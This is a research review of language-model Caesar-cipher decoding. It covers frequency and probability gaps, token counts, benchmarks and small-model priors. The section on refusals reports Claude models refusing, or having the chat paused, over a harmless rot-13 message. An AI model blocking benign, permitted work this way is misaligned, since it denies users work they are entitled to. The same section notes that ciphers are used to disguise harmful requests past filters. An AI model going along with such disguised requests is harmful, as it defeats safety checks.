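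### Rot-12 catches up on likely sentences

The frequency gap changed far more than the probability gap. On likely sentences, GPT-4 had scored 51% on rot-13 and under 3% on rot-12, while o1-preview did about equally well on both. GPT-4's odds of success had been at least 34 times as high on rot-13, so the gap shrank greatly in log-odds as well as in percentage points. We would expect this if o1-preview used its hidden reasoning to apply a general method that GPT-4 couldn't carry out in a direct answer.

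McCoy and colleagues saw the same pattern in four other pairs of tasks, each with a common and a rare version. The earlier models had done much better on the common version of at least some pairs, while o1-preview did about equally well on both versions of every pair. But many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a remaining difference.

An invented example shows how this could happen with ciphers. Suppose that switching from rot-13 to rot-12 always halves o1-preview's odds of success. On high-probability sentences, its odds would fall from 11.5 to 5.75, lowering its accuracy from 92% to 85%. With 100 sentences per score, that 7-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. On low-probability sentences, the same halving would lower its accuracy from 47% to 31%, a 16-point difference and about 2.4 standard errors. The same effect on the odds would therefore be easier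 to detect on the low-probability sentences.

The researchers therefore compared the two shifts on the medium- and low-probability sentences, and o1-preview did better on rot-13 in both sets. They also retested sorting with new lists in which every word began with *i*, because the original lists could usually be sorted by first letter alone. o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the new lists into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is much rarer in web text.

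The sorting result makes it more likely that the difference between rot-13 and rot-12 is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the probability gap. McCoy and colleagues plot standard errors for these comparisons but report no significance tests. The medium and low sets also contain the same words, so they don't confirm the difference independently. A paired test would help. Each sentence appears in both ciphers, so the test could compare how many sentences o1-preview decoded only from rot-13 with how many it decoded only from rot-12.

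Accuracy was about the same for both shifts on likely sentences but fell further for rot-12 on unlikely ones, so the probability gap must have been wider for rot-12 than for rot-13. The ceiling alone could produce this difference in percentage points, as in the invented example. The Bayesian argument also predicts a wider gap for rot-12 if o1-preview read the letters less reliably in rot-12 than in rot-13.

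The symmetry of rot-13 could explain part of its lead here too. But o1-preview can reason before it answers, so it could start again if shifting rot-12 text in the wrong direction produced gibberish. This kind of mistake might therefore lead to extra work more often than to a wrong answer.

### Counting hidden tokens

McCoy and colleagues used the length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning as a second measure of difficulty, which, unlike accuracy, has no ceiling at 100%. They compared the median number of tokens for each group of examples so that a few extremely long attempts would have little influence.

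O1-preview used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, although its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, with accuracies of 99.9% and 100%. In each of the other three pairs of tasks, including sorting, the two token counts were almost the same.

These extra tokens may have helped produce the equal scores. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose smoothly as the model used more computation while answering. If the same holds for ciphers, limiting o1-preview to the number of tokens it normally used for rot-13 should lower its rot-12 accuracy. In that case, rot-12's lower frequency would have made o1-preview slower and more expensive to use, rather than less accurate.

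In all four tasks that varied output probability, o1-preview also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. The cipher sentences have the same average number of characters in every set, so longer messages don't explain this.

What the model did with the extra tokens is less clear. It may have had difficulty decoding the letters, or it may have decoded them correctly at once and then checked them repeatedly because *Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?* looked like a mistake. The unlikely sentences also produced many more failures, and failed attempts may run longer than successful ones. Comparing token counts for correct answers alone would remove the effect of failures, which matters less when comparing rot-12 with rot-13 because their accuracies were nearly equal.

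Token counts also don't always reveal a difference in performance. On the original lists, o1-preview used about the same number of tokens to sort in either direction, but on the harder lists it was worse at reverse order. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared how much text various models use to reason and found that the token counts reported by developers' services were unreliable in many cases. Its example was Claude, so it gives a general reason to treat such counts with care but no evidence that o1-preview's are wrong.

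### Two places where the bias could enter

McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations for o1-preview's remaining sensitivity to probability. They had only public information about how the model worked. (One of them, Shunyu Yao, had joined OpenAI by then and took no part in the speculation.)

One possibility is that the bias enters as the model writes. O1-preview still produced text one token at a time, and any system trained to predict text should lean towards probable wording. Prabhakar and colleagues found such effects in ordinary chains of thought. In that work, probability had little effect on how accurately GPT-4 decoded individual letters, and most of the accuracy gap between probable and improbable words appeared when it joined the letters into a word. If o1-preview behaved similarly, the bias would enter late in its reasoning, when it turned a list of letters into a sentence.

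The bias may instead enter when the model chooses between lines of reasoning. Suppose o1-preview decoded the end of the bridge sentence three times and got *owl*, *owl* and *own*. A majority vote would give the correct answer, *owl*, but choosing the sentence that sounds most plausible would give *own*. Reinforcement learning might encourage the model to choose by plausibility, because in most problems an odd-looking answer is more likely to be wrong.

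If the bias came only from writing, the correct sentence would often be missing from the reasoning, whereas if it came from choosing, the correct sentence would appear and the model would then reject it. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI hid the reasoning, but the same test would work on a model that shows its full chain of thought. Both explanations could also be true, since a model that writes *own* too often and then prefers it would make the error more often than a model with only one of those habits.

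### Decoding with a program

McCoy and colleagues were unsure what would remove the bias completely. They suggested giving models components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python code. A short program that subtracts the shift from each letter can decode *owl* as accurately as *own*, and rot-12 as accurately as rot-13.

Willison noted that o1-preview did not support tools through OpenAI's API at launch, so its cipher scores reflect what it could do by generating text.

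A model that uses a program still has to copy the ciphertext into the code correctly and choose the right direction for the shift. It may then have to copy the result into its answer, where it could still "correct" *owl* to *own*. Sending the program's output straight to the user would avoid this second copying step. A test of such a system should score the program's output and the model's answer separately, as Prabhakar and colleagues did with GPT-4's written letters and its final word.

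## Caesar decoding by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and later models

Most tests of later models use ordinary messages encoded with common shifts, which o1-preview already decoded with few errors. We can't tell from high scores on these tests whether unlikely messages and rare shifts are still harder to decode. Two studies cover fewer of the newest models but are more useful for answering this question, because both vary the shift and one also varies the plaintext.

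### A benchmark of 501 texts in rot-3

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, enciphered 501 texts with nine methods, including a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude wrote 433 of the texts, which include general English and legal, medical and social media passages. The other 68 are Shakespearean lines and sentences in British and Irish dialects. Text written by a language model is probably quite predictable, perhaps especially to models from the same company.

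Unlike in the earlier studies, the models also had to identify the cipher. The basic prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis and lists methods to consider, with Caesar first, but does not state which cipher or shift was used. A second prompt names the nine possible methods and shows one solved example of each. Its Caesar example, the sentence about the quick brown fox, uses the same shift of 3 as the test.

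Besides exact matches, Maskey and colleagues report a similarity score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. Random guesses average about 0.19, so a score near that level is not evidence that a model decoded anything. The last column of the table covers Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, so *a* becomes *z* and *b* becomes *y*.

| Model | Caesar, exact match | Caesar, similarity | Atbash, exact match |
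|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 1.00 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 0.88 | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 0.86 | 18% |
| Gemini | 3% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 1% | 0.20 | 0% |
| Mistral Instruct | 0% | 0.21 | 0% |
| o4-mini (prompt with examples) | 90% | 0.98 | 88% |

The reasoning model o4-mini received only the prompt with examples, so its row is not directly comparable with the others. With examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 99% on Caesar. GPT-4o matched o4-mini at 90%, while Mistral Large scored 8%, Gemini 4% and Mistral Instruct 1%.

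GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are the most useful pair for judging the effect of model size. GPT-4o's exact-match rate on the Caesar texts was 25 percentage points higher, but the two models' similarity scores were almost equal. If exact matches count as 1, GPT-4o's wrong answers had an average similarity to the correct text of about 0.65, compared with about 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o probably missed the cipher altogether on some texts, while GPT-4o-mini more often decoded the message with a few mistakes.

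### What the examples taught GPT-4o

Maskey and colleagues think GPT-4o improved from 66% to 90% because it learned the letter mapping from a single example. I think the example more likely helped it recognise the cipher.

With examples, GPT-4o's score on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, rose from 0.82 to 0.98. This implies that its wrong answers averaged about 0.47 without examples and 0.8 with them, so the examples seem to have removed mainly the complete failures. GPT-4o also identified the encryption method more often, averaging 38% of texts across all nine ciphers without examples and 68% with them.

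An experiment by Musawi and Lu supports the same interpretation. They told GPT-4o the shift and gave it 50 solved examples, enough to cover every letter of the alphabet. When it had to output only the answer, its accuracy hardly improved on shifts of 6, 9 and 12. If GPT-4o could learn a mapping from one example, 50 should have helped.

Some of GPT-4o's failures could also be unfinished answers. The basic prompt asks for a detailed analysis, but the models could write at most 1,536 tokens, and working through a 300-character text letter by letter might use most of that.

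### Caesar against Atbash

Atbash can serve as a rough stand-in for a rare shift. Like a shift cipher, it replaces each letter with one fixed letter, and its ciphertext has about as many tokens as Caesar ciphertext (2.44 and 2.48 times as many as the plaintext, respectively). GPT-4o decoded 66% of the Caesar texts but only 12% of the Atbash ones. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each cipher appears in training text.

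That is plausible, but Atbash differs from rot-3 in other ways. Atbash moves each letter by a different amount, and the average distance is 6.5 places, counting the shorter way round the alphabet, compared with 3 for rot-3. A model that decodes by counting letters would therefore find Atbash harder even if it had seen both ciphers equally often. The model also has to recognise the cipher first. Comparing rot-3 with rot-4 would have avoided most of these differences.

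The drop from Caesar to Atbash varies widely between models. GPT-4o's odds of success were about 14 times as high on Caesar as on Atbash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 4 times, GPT-4o-mini's about 3 times and o4-mini's only 1.2 times. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o on Atbash, so the larger model was better only on Caesar, the more familiar cipher. The small drop for o4-mini suggests that training to reason helps with less familiar ciphers, although its prompt included a solved Atbash example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on Atbash without an example, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's broader conclusion that models decode only ciphers that appeared in their training data, unless Claude's training data included plenty of Atbash.

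Morse code and Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a five-letter string of *A*s and *B*s, show a similar contrast. Both increase the number of tokens about seven or eight times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 96% of the Morse texts and GPT-4o decoded 81%, but neither model decoded any of the Bacon texts.

### Shakespeare, quotations and long texts

Some of the benchmark's plaintexts are less typical of modern writing than others, though none are deliberately improbable. GPT-4o scored 8% on Shakespearean lines and 24% on ordinary text, GPT-4o-mini scored 3% and 16%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30% and 39%. GPT-4o's best domain was well-known quotations (34%), some of which it may have memorized.

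These figures appear to combine several ciphers, since Claude's are far below its 98% on Caesar. They are based on only 34 Shakespearean texts and 28 quotations. They are consistent with an effect of output probability, but we can't calculate a probability gap for rot-3 from them. Claude's smaller relative drop may partly come from combining ciphers it nearly always solved with ciphers it never solved.

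Individual errors are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added "It does" to the start of an Atbash line that began "No good at all that I can do for him", which makes the sentence more natural. GPT-4o-mini decoded "Patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations". Gemini decoded "The parties agree" as "the answers judge", in which both wrong words have the right number of letters. These errors resemble those that GPT-4 made in 2023.

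The drop on longer texts is weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 23% on short texts to 4% on long ones, but there are also more chances to make a mistake in a longer text. Without plaintexts of equal length, we can't separate the effect of length from the effect of probability.

### Natural and nonsense words at several shifts

Musawi and Lu varied the plaintext, enciphering 25 texts of English words and 25 of random nonsense words with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. They told the models which shift to use. With an open-ended prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings without being told to when decoding. The table gives GPT-4o's exact-match accuracy, and each score is based on 25 texts.

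| Shift | English words | Nonsense words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 72 points |
| 6 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 9 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |

GPT-4o decoded every English text in rot-3 but failed on 18 of the 25 nonsense texts in the same cipher. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few texts. The gap between its accuracy on probable and improbable text was large at all three shifts, although nonsense words are a more extreme test than shuffled English sentences.

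Rot-3 has an advantage only on English words. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how particular English words look in rot-3, which would not help with nonsense. If so, the frequency of a shift can affect whole words as well as letters. O1-preview's higher accuracy on rot-13 than on rot-12 in shuffled sentences is compatible with this, because those sentences still consist of real words. However, the samples are too small to settle the question. If accuracy on nonsense words had fallen by the same proportion as on English words, it would have dropped from 28% to about 19%, or from seven correct texts to five, whereas GPT-4o got eight right at a shift of 9.

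The effect of context appears within the first few letters of GPT-4o's answers. At a shift of 6, the first letter was right in 92% of the outputs for English words and 98% for nonsense words. For the third letter, the figures were 82% and 76%. At a shift of 3, the third-letter figures were 100% and 76%. The first two letters of an English word often make the third predictable, but the first letter has no such context. These figures combine encoding with decoding, so the effect in decoding alone may be larger.

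GPT-4o was much less accurate when asked for the answer alone. For encoding and decoding combined, it scored 64%, 11% and 4% on English words at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, compared with 82%, 40% and 34% under the open-ended prompt. On nonsense words it scored 10%, 0% and 2%, compared with 16%, 20% and 18%. Writing out the steps helped most at the rarer shifts, 6 and 9, but accuracy on English words was still much lower there than at a shift of 3.

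The open models in the study mostly failed. Llama 3.1 70B got no complete text right at shifts of 3, 6 or 9, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 14% at best for encoding and decoding combined. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, encoded 20% of the English texts at a shift of 3, while Qwen2.5-32B encoded none. QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense texts, often because it treated the nonsense words as a sign of error and kept rechecking its answer until it ran out of tokens.

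DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, also wrote that the result "does not make sense in English" when decoding the nonsense phrase *rakibo zlmqwe*, but it eventually decoded it correctly. It then failed to encode the phrase in all five attempts. Four of the wrong answers contain all the right letters with two neighbours swapped, such as *udnelr* for *udnler*. R1 had evidently shifted these letters correctly but put them together in the wrong order. One phrase is far too little to estimate accuracy, but the error is similar to GPT-4's departures from its own written steps.

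### All 25 shifts, but only likely words

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) covered every shift, using seven-letter words from the most probable of Prabhakar and colleagues' five bins. It sampled 25 words per shift, or 625 for each model and prompt. The study mainly tested a way of generating instructions, but the scores below come from a simple prompt that gives a short task description and elicits reasoning.

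| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.8% | 70B: 30.4% | 405B: 44.2% |
| Mistral | Nemo 12B: 0% | Small 2: 1.8% | Large 2: 38.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash 8B: 3.5% | Flash: 6.9% | Pro: 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash Lite: 36.2% | Flash: 54.2% | Pro: 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | mini: 77.4% | – | GPT-4o: 79.5% |

Larger models generally did better on likely words, but the two largest Gemini 2.0 models scored about the same, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On the rot-3 texts, the two GPT-4o models differed by 25 points. Seven-letter words give a model fewer chances to make the occasional mistake that spoils a long text. Newer training also matters. Mistral Small 3 scored 18.2%, ten times its predecessor's score.

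OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 93.6% at its low reasoning setting, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high, where it made 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all 10 errors fell on the 22 rare shifts, its average accuracy on those would be 98.2%, so its average frequency gap at the high setting was at most 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that reasoning models can decode likely words at almost any shift. Accuracy on a single shift could still be much lower, since all 10 errors might be among the 25 words for that shift. Scores this close to 100% could also hide a difference that would appear on harder plaintexts, as happened with o1-preview. The test didn't measure o3-mini's probability gap, because every word came from the most likely bin.

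For the largest model in each non-reasoning family, instructions produced by the new method improved accuracy more on less common shifts. Chen and colleagues think the instructions helped models wrap round the end of the alphabet. The larger gains suggest these models still had more trouble with rare shifts, although accuracy on common shifts may have had less room to improve. At rot-10, GPT-4o often mixed up the positions of *s* and *t*.

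### Refusals and answers in the wrong form

A model can score zero for reasons other than decoding errors. When Chen and colleagues asked o3-mini to choose a strategy before reasoning, its score at the high setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6%, which they attribute to answers in the wrong format. QwQ-32B leaves some answers unfinished, more often when the plaintext is unlikely. Counting these as decoding errors would exaggerate how much worse it decodes letters in unlikely plaintexts than in likely ones, though a missing answer is still a failure for someone who just wants the message.

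Safety filters can also stop a model from answering. For *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, the programming author Sweigart (2026) sent four chat models the same rot-13 message in April 2026, asking them to call him Christopher if they understood. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 never replied because its safety filter paused the chat. He then switched to Sonnet 4, which also refused. He quotes Anthropic's help page, which warns that the filters can react to encoded text because it may resemble an attempt to get around safety rules.

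A filter can reasonably look for this, since people use ciphers to disguise harmful requests. But a refusal then doesn't show whether the model could decode the message. A filter that recognised rot-13 more readily than rot-12 could even make rot-13, the more common shift, look harder to decode. Experimenters therefore need to report refusals separately from wrong plaintexts.

The other three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, a DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, all understood the message. Sweigart concludes that even "instant" models can read a Caesar cipher, but all three displayed some thinking before they answered, so the trial is weak evidence of how well they decode without it. DeepSeek's visible reasoning went through the message letter by letter and took 21 seconds. The trial also used only one easy sentence in the most common shift, and a model that could decode only half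 of such sentences would still pass half the time. GPT-5.2 replied only "Yes, Christopher.", which doesn't require decoding every word correctly.

### When the model can run a program

Running code would make decoding easy almost regardless of how well a model reads letters itself. One commenter on the post *LLMs are getting better at character-level text manipulation* wished that OpenAI would tell its models to write and run a program whenever someone asks about characters or encodings. That would be sensible for users, but in an experiment on probability it would replace the process under study.

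Musawi and Lu used OpenAI's API without external tools and asked GPT-4o to write a Python function to decode the text and then give the answer. When the researchers ran the functions themselves, every one produced the correct text, for both English and nonsense words and at every shift. GPT-4o's own answers were no better than with the other prompts and were still much more accurate on English words than on nonsense words.

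In a chat service, it can be hard to tell whether the model decoded the text itself or used a tool. DeepSeek's full reasoning in the April trial shows that it decoded the text itself, but the OpenAI and Google services displayed only shortened versions of their models' reasoning. A controlled test would have to switch tools off or record when the model used them.

### GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and their successors

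There seems to be no published test that varies either the shift or the probability of the plaintext for GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 or any later model in those families. Their gaps may well be narrower than GPT-4o's, and o3-mini's results make a small frequency gap on likely words quite believable. But their success on ordinary messages can't establish that their gaps are narrower, because GPT-4o had a 72-point probability gap despite a perfect score on English words in rot-3.

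Testing models on new likely and unlikely sentences, built like those of McCoy and colleagues and enciphered in both rot-13 and rot-12, would measure how much accuracy depends on the sentence's probability and on the shift. If a strong model scored near 100% in all four conditions, longer plaintexts or a limit on reasoning tokens might reveal a remaining difference.

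## Small open models and the shifts they guess

Most small open models decode ciphers too badly for their accuracy to show the effect of size, even though their developers publish parameter counts and anyone can run them. For example, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama 2 scored 0% on most tasks in preliminary tests by McCoy and colleagues. In the journal paper, McCoy and colleagues call these models "smaller-scale" but don't give their parameter counts, and each name covers models of more than one size.

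In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) avoided the floor effect by giving small models messages with nothing to decode and measuring which shifts they guessed.

### Random letters and 26 possible answers

The study is mainly about social bias, and the cipher experiment was a trial run for its method. The experiment used Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Cheng and colleagues generated 200 strings of random lower-case letters. They told each model that a Caesar cipher had produced the string and asked for the shift as a single integer from 0 to 25. (A shift of 0 leaves the text unchanged.) For each string, they recorded the log probability that the model gave to each of the 26 numbers. This measure has no floor, because a model assigns these probabilities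 however badly it decodes.

Shifting a random string gives another equally random string, so no shift should be a better answer than any other. A particular string may by chance look slightly more like English under one shift, but this should happen about equally often for every shift and roughly cancel out over 200 strings. Any consistent preference for certain shifts must therefore come from the model or the wording of the question.

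The method describes this preference with a prior vector θ, which contains 26 probabilities that add up to 1. It works with log ratios, comparing each shift with the last candidate, 25:

u_k = ln(θ_k / θ_25).

For string i, let y_i be the same log ratios calculated from the model's output. The method assumes that

y_i = u + δ_i + noise,

where δ_i is the evidence term, or how strongly string i itself favours each shift over a shift of 25. If the string were a real message in rot-3 and the model could read it, the evidence term for 3 would be large. For random strings, Cheng and colleagues treat the evidence as equal for all shifts, so δ_i is zero and only u and the noise remain.

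They estimate u by minimising

(1 / 2σ²) Σ ‖y_i − u‖² + (τ / 2) ‖u‖².

The first part penalises estimates far from the observed log ratios. The second pulls the estimate towards zero, where all 26 shifts are equally likely. The noise variance σ² comes from the spread of the model's outputs, and τ, which sets the strength of the pull, is 1. The researchers find the minimum by gradient descent, but with no evidence term it is also simply the average of the 200 log ratios multiplied by 200 / (200 + τσ²). If σ² were 1, this would shrink the average by about half a percent.

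As an invented example, suppose there were only three candidate shifts, 3, 13 and 25, with average log ratios of 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives estimated preferences of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with a known prior and evidence that favoured shifts of 12 or 18. The method recovered the prior, while the evidence skewed the result of simple averaging. This is a fair check of the algorithm, but the correction isn't necessary for the random strings, so simple averaging of their log ratios should work almost as well.

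### Which shifts the models favour

A model with no preference would give each shift a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. All three models departed clearly from this. Cheng and colleagues plot the probabilities for individual shifts and describe the main features in words. The table summarises their description.

| Model | Parameters | Preferred shifts | Match with the common shifts (1, 3 and 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
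| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | a few shifts, mostly small | partial at best |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | one dominant peak | probably 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | more spread out, with more weight on large shifts than Gemma | no clear match |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the peak for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma may reflect Caesar's own shift of 3. They don't mention a peak at 13 for any model, although rot-13 is by far the most common shift on the web.

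This may be because the question uses the term "Caesar cipher", and people usually call rot-13 by its own name. When Musawi and Lu asked six models whether they knew the Caesar cipher, all six illustrated it with a shift of 1, 3 or both, and none used 13. The guesses may therefore reflect the shifts used in explanations of Caesar ciphers more than the ciphers the model has seen most often. The credible intervals for the estimates are fairly narrow, but they don't include the uncertainty that comes from the wording of the question.

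The models may also prefer some numbers to others. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so 13 is a 1 followed by a 3, while Llama 3.2 can write 13 as a single token. If Gemma's score for the answer 1 leaves out the token that ends the answer, it includes the probability of every answer beginning with 1 and can't be lower than the score for 13. That could account for some of Gemma's preference for small shifts. Asking the same models to pick a number from 0 to 25, without mentioning a cipher, would help separate a preference for certain numbers from a preference for certain shifts.

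The larger Gemma model had a stronger preference for particular shifts. This fits the idea that a stronger model can also have a stronger prior, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, which differ in amount of training text as well as size.

### Guessing a shift is different from decoding it

Cheng and colleagues did not measure decoding accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether Gemma decodes rot-3 more accurately than rot-12. A model that answered 3 to every question would have the strongest possible preference for rot-3, yet might be unable to decode a single letter.

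A preference for certain shifts matters most when the model has to work out the shift. In the benchmark of 501 rot-3 texts, always guessing 3 would have given the right shift every time. But if a message is in rot-12 and the model starts with a 40 to 1 preference for 3 over 12, the evidence from the letters must be stronger than 40 to 1 in favour of 12 to make 12 the better guess. The preference should matter much less when the prompt states the shift, as it does in most of the decoding experiments.

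The same method could measure ability if real ciphertext replaced the random strings. The evidence term would then show how much the letters raised the probability of the correct shift, even in a model that never gave the right answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest extending their work to prompts that contain evidence, though they don't propose this test.

Some evidence suggests that Llama 3.2 3B also falls back on common shifts when it writes. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues tried to push the model towards particular ciphers with steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers add while the model is writing. They calculated these vectors from the difference between enciphered text and the same text in English. When they steered the model towards rot-7 or rot-21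 on prompts that asked for cipher text or for the word matching a definition, it replied mostly in rot-13, with some English. On ordinary questions, its replies included both rot-13 and rot-3.

Gross and colleagues conclude that the model is more familiar with shifts of 3 and 13. That seems likely, but they used GPT-4o to identify the cipher in each reply, and GPT-4o may be more likely to label garbled text as rot-13 than as rot-7. Decoding the replies with a program at all 25 shifts would settle this.

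### An 8-billion-parameter model on rot-1

Small models can also score above the floor when the task is easier. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 single words in rot-1 to decode, with a prompt that showed it how to work letter by letter. It decoded 31.9% of the words correctly and did better on common words than on uncommon ones.

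One of Llama 3's errors was on *jogjefm*, which is *infidel* in rot-1. The model wrote all seven letters correctly in its steps and then answered "infield". GPT-4 also gave some wrong answers after correct steps, so this kind of error is not limited to large models.

Zhang and colleagues measured Llama 3's preferences among plaintexts much as Cheng and colleagues later measured preferences among shifts. They asked the model to guess the decoded word before showing it any ciphertext, and recorded the probability it assigned to the first token of each possible answer. They then gave it the ciphertext and compared these preferences with its intermediate answer at each of its 32 layers. Most layers matched the preferences on either nearly every question or almost none, which suggests that the prior affects the answer in particular parts of the network.

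Telling Llama 3 not to rely on its prior knowledge raised its accuracy only from 31.9% to 34.5%. Training a small set of added parameters on a few thousand examples raised accuracy to 99.2% on words whose answer tokens had not appeared in those examples. The researchers argue that Llama 3 already had the information it needed and that its prior had led it away from the correct answer.

The *infidel* error supports this, since the model had already written the right letters. But thousands of solved examples could also have taught the model to shift letters more accurately. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on two tasks where the prior should matter little, multiplication and repeating a letter a set number of times, and it improved less. This supports their explanation, although multiplication may just be harder to learn. Scoring the letters in the steps before and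 after training would be a more direct test.

Evidently, 8 billion parameters are enough to decode single words in rot-1 almost perfectly. The model might not learn every shift so easily, because rot-1 is common and the easiest shift to count. The slightly later Llama 3.1 8B decoded only 0.8% of likely words, averaged over all 25 shifts. A model that decoded 31.9% of words in rot-1 and none in any other shift would average 1.3%, so the two results are compatible despite the different prompts.

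### Two sizes of Llama and Qwen

Musawi and Lu made the most detailed comparison of sizes within open families. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Almost none of the models' answers were entirely correct, so the character error rate is more informative. It measures how far an answer is from the correct text, as the edit distance divided by the length of the text. Unrelated texts would probably score around 0.8.

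The error rates below are for English texts with the open-ended prompt. The last column pools four shifts and three prompts. All the figures combine encoding and decoding.

| Model | Error rate, rot-3 | Error rate, rot-12 | Difference | First letter correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 28.2% |
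| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 49.0% |

The larger model did better in both families, and the difference between rot-3 and rot-12 widened. It also widened on nonsense words, from 0.07 to 0.10 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.35 for Qwen. We would expect this if models begin to decode the common shift, rot-3, first as their accuracy rises from its lowest level. But rot-3 also takes fewer steps than rot-12, so an improvement in counting over short distances could produce the same pattern.

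The results for likely and unlikely plaintexts are inconsistent. At a shift of 3, the larger Llama made fewer errors on English than on nonsense (0.72 against 0.79), while the larger Qwen made more (0.56 against 0.48). At a shift of 6, both differences reversed. Combining encoding with decoding may have obscured any effect.

Musawi and Lu ran these models with 4-bit quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. This could have lowered the models' accuracy, perhaps by different amounts for models of different sizes.

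A correct lookup table was not enough for the larger Qwen to decode the text. When the prompt asked for a table first, 61% of its tables for English texts were correct, but at most 2% of its converted texts were correct at any shift. The larger Llama wrote fewer correct tables than the smaller one for English texts (11% against 44%) but more for nonsense texts (42.5% against 16%). The table depends only on the shift, so this reversal suggests that the models were sensitive to irrelevant details of the prompt.

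### Size or training

Differences between families can be as large as differences between sizes. Qwen2.5 7B got the first letter right about as often as Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times its size. Gross and colleagues also found differences between families when they asked three models of nearly equal size to write common words in cipher without reasoning first. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B got none of 30 answers right in rot-3 or rot-13, though many were only one or two characters off. Qwen 3 8B got 12 right in rot-3 and 5 in rot-13. Size can't explain these differences, so they must come from the models' training or design.

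Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. In the longest such series, Llama 3.1, accuracy on likely words rose with each step from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. But developers may train different sizes for different lengths of time or use a large model to help train a small one. None of these experiments isolates the effect of size from the effects of training data and method. The Llama series also included no unlikely words, so it can't show how the probability gap changes with size.

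Pythia would be better suited to this because the research group EleutherAI trained this family of open models at many sizes on the same text in the same order. There seems to be no published test of Pythia on shift ciphers, and even its largest model, with 12 billion parameters, might well score near zero on whole sentences. Researchers could instead measure the probability that each model gives to the correct plaintext, using likely and unlikely words at both common and rare shifts. The models might first need brief training on ciphers.
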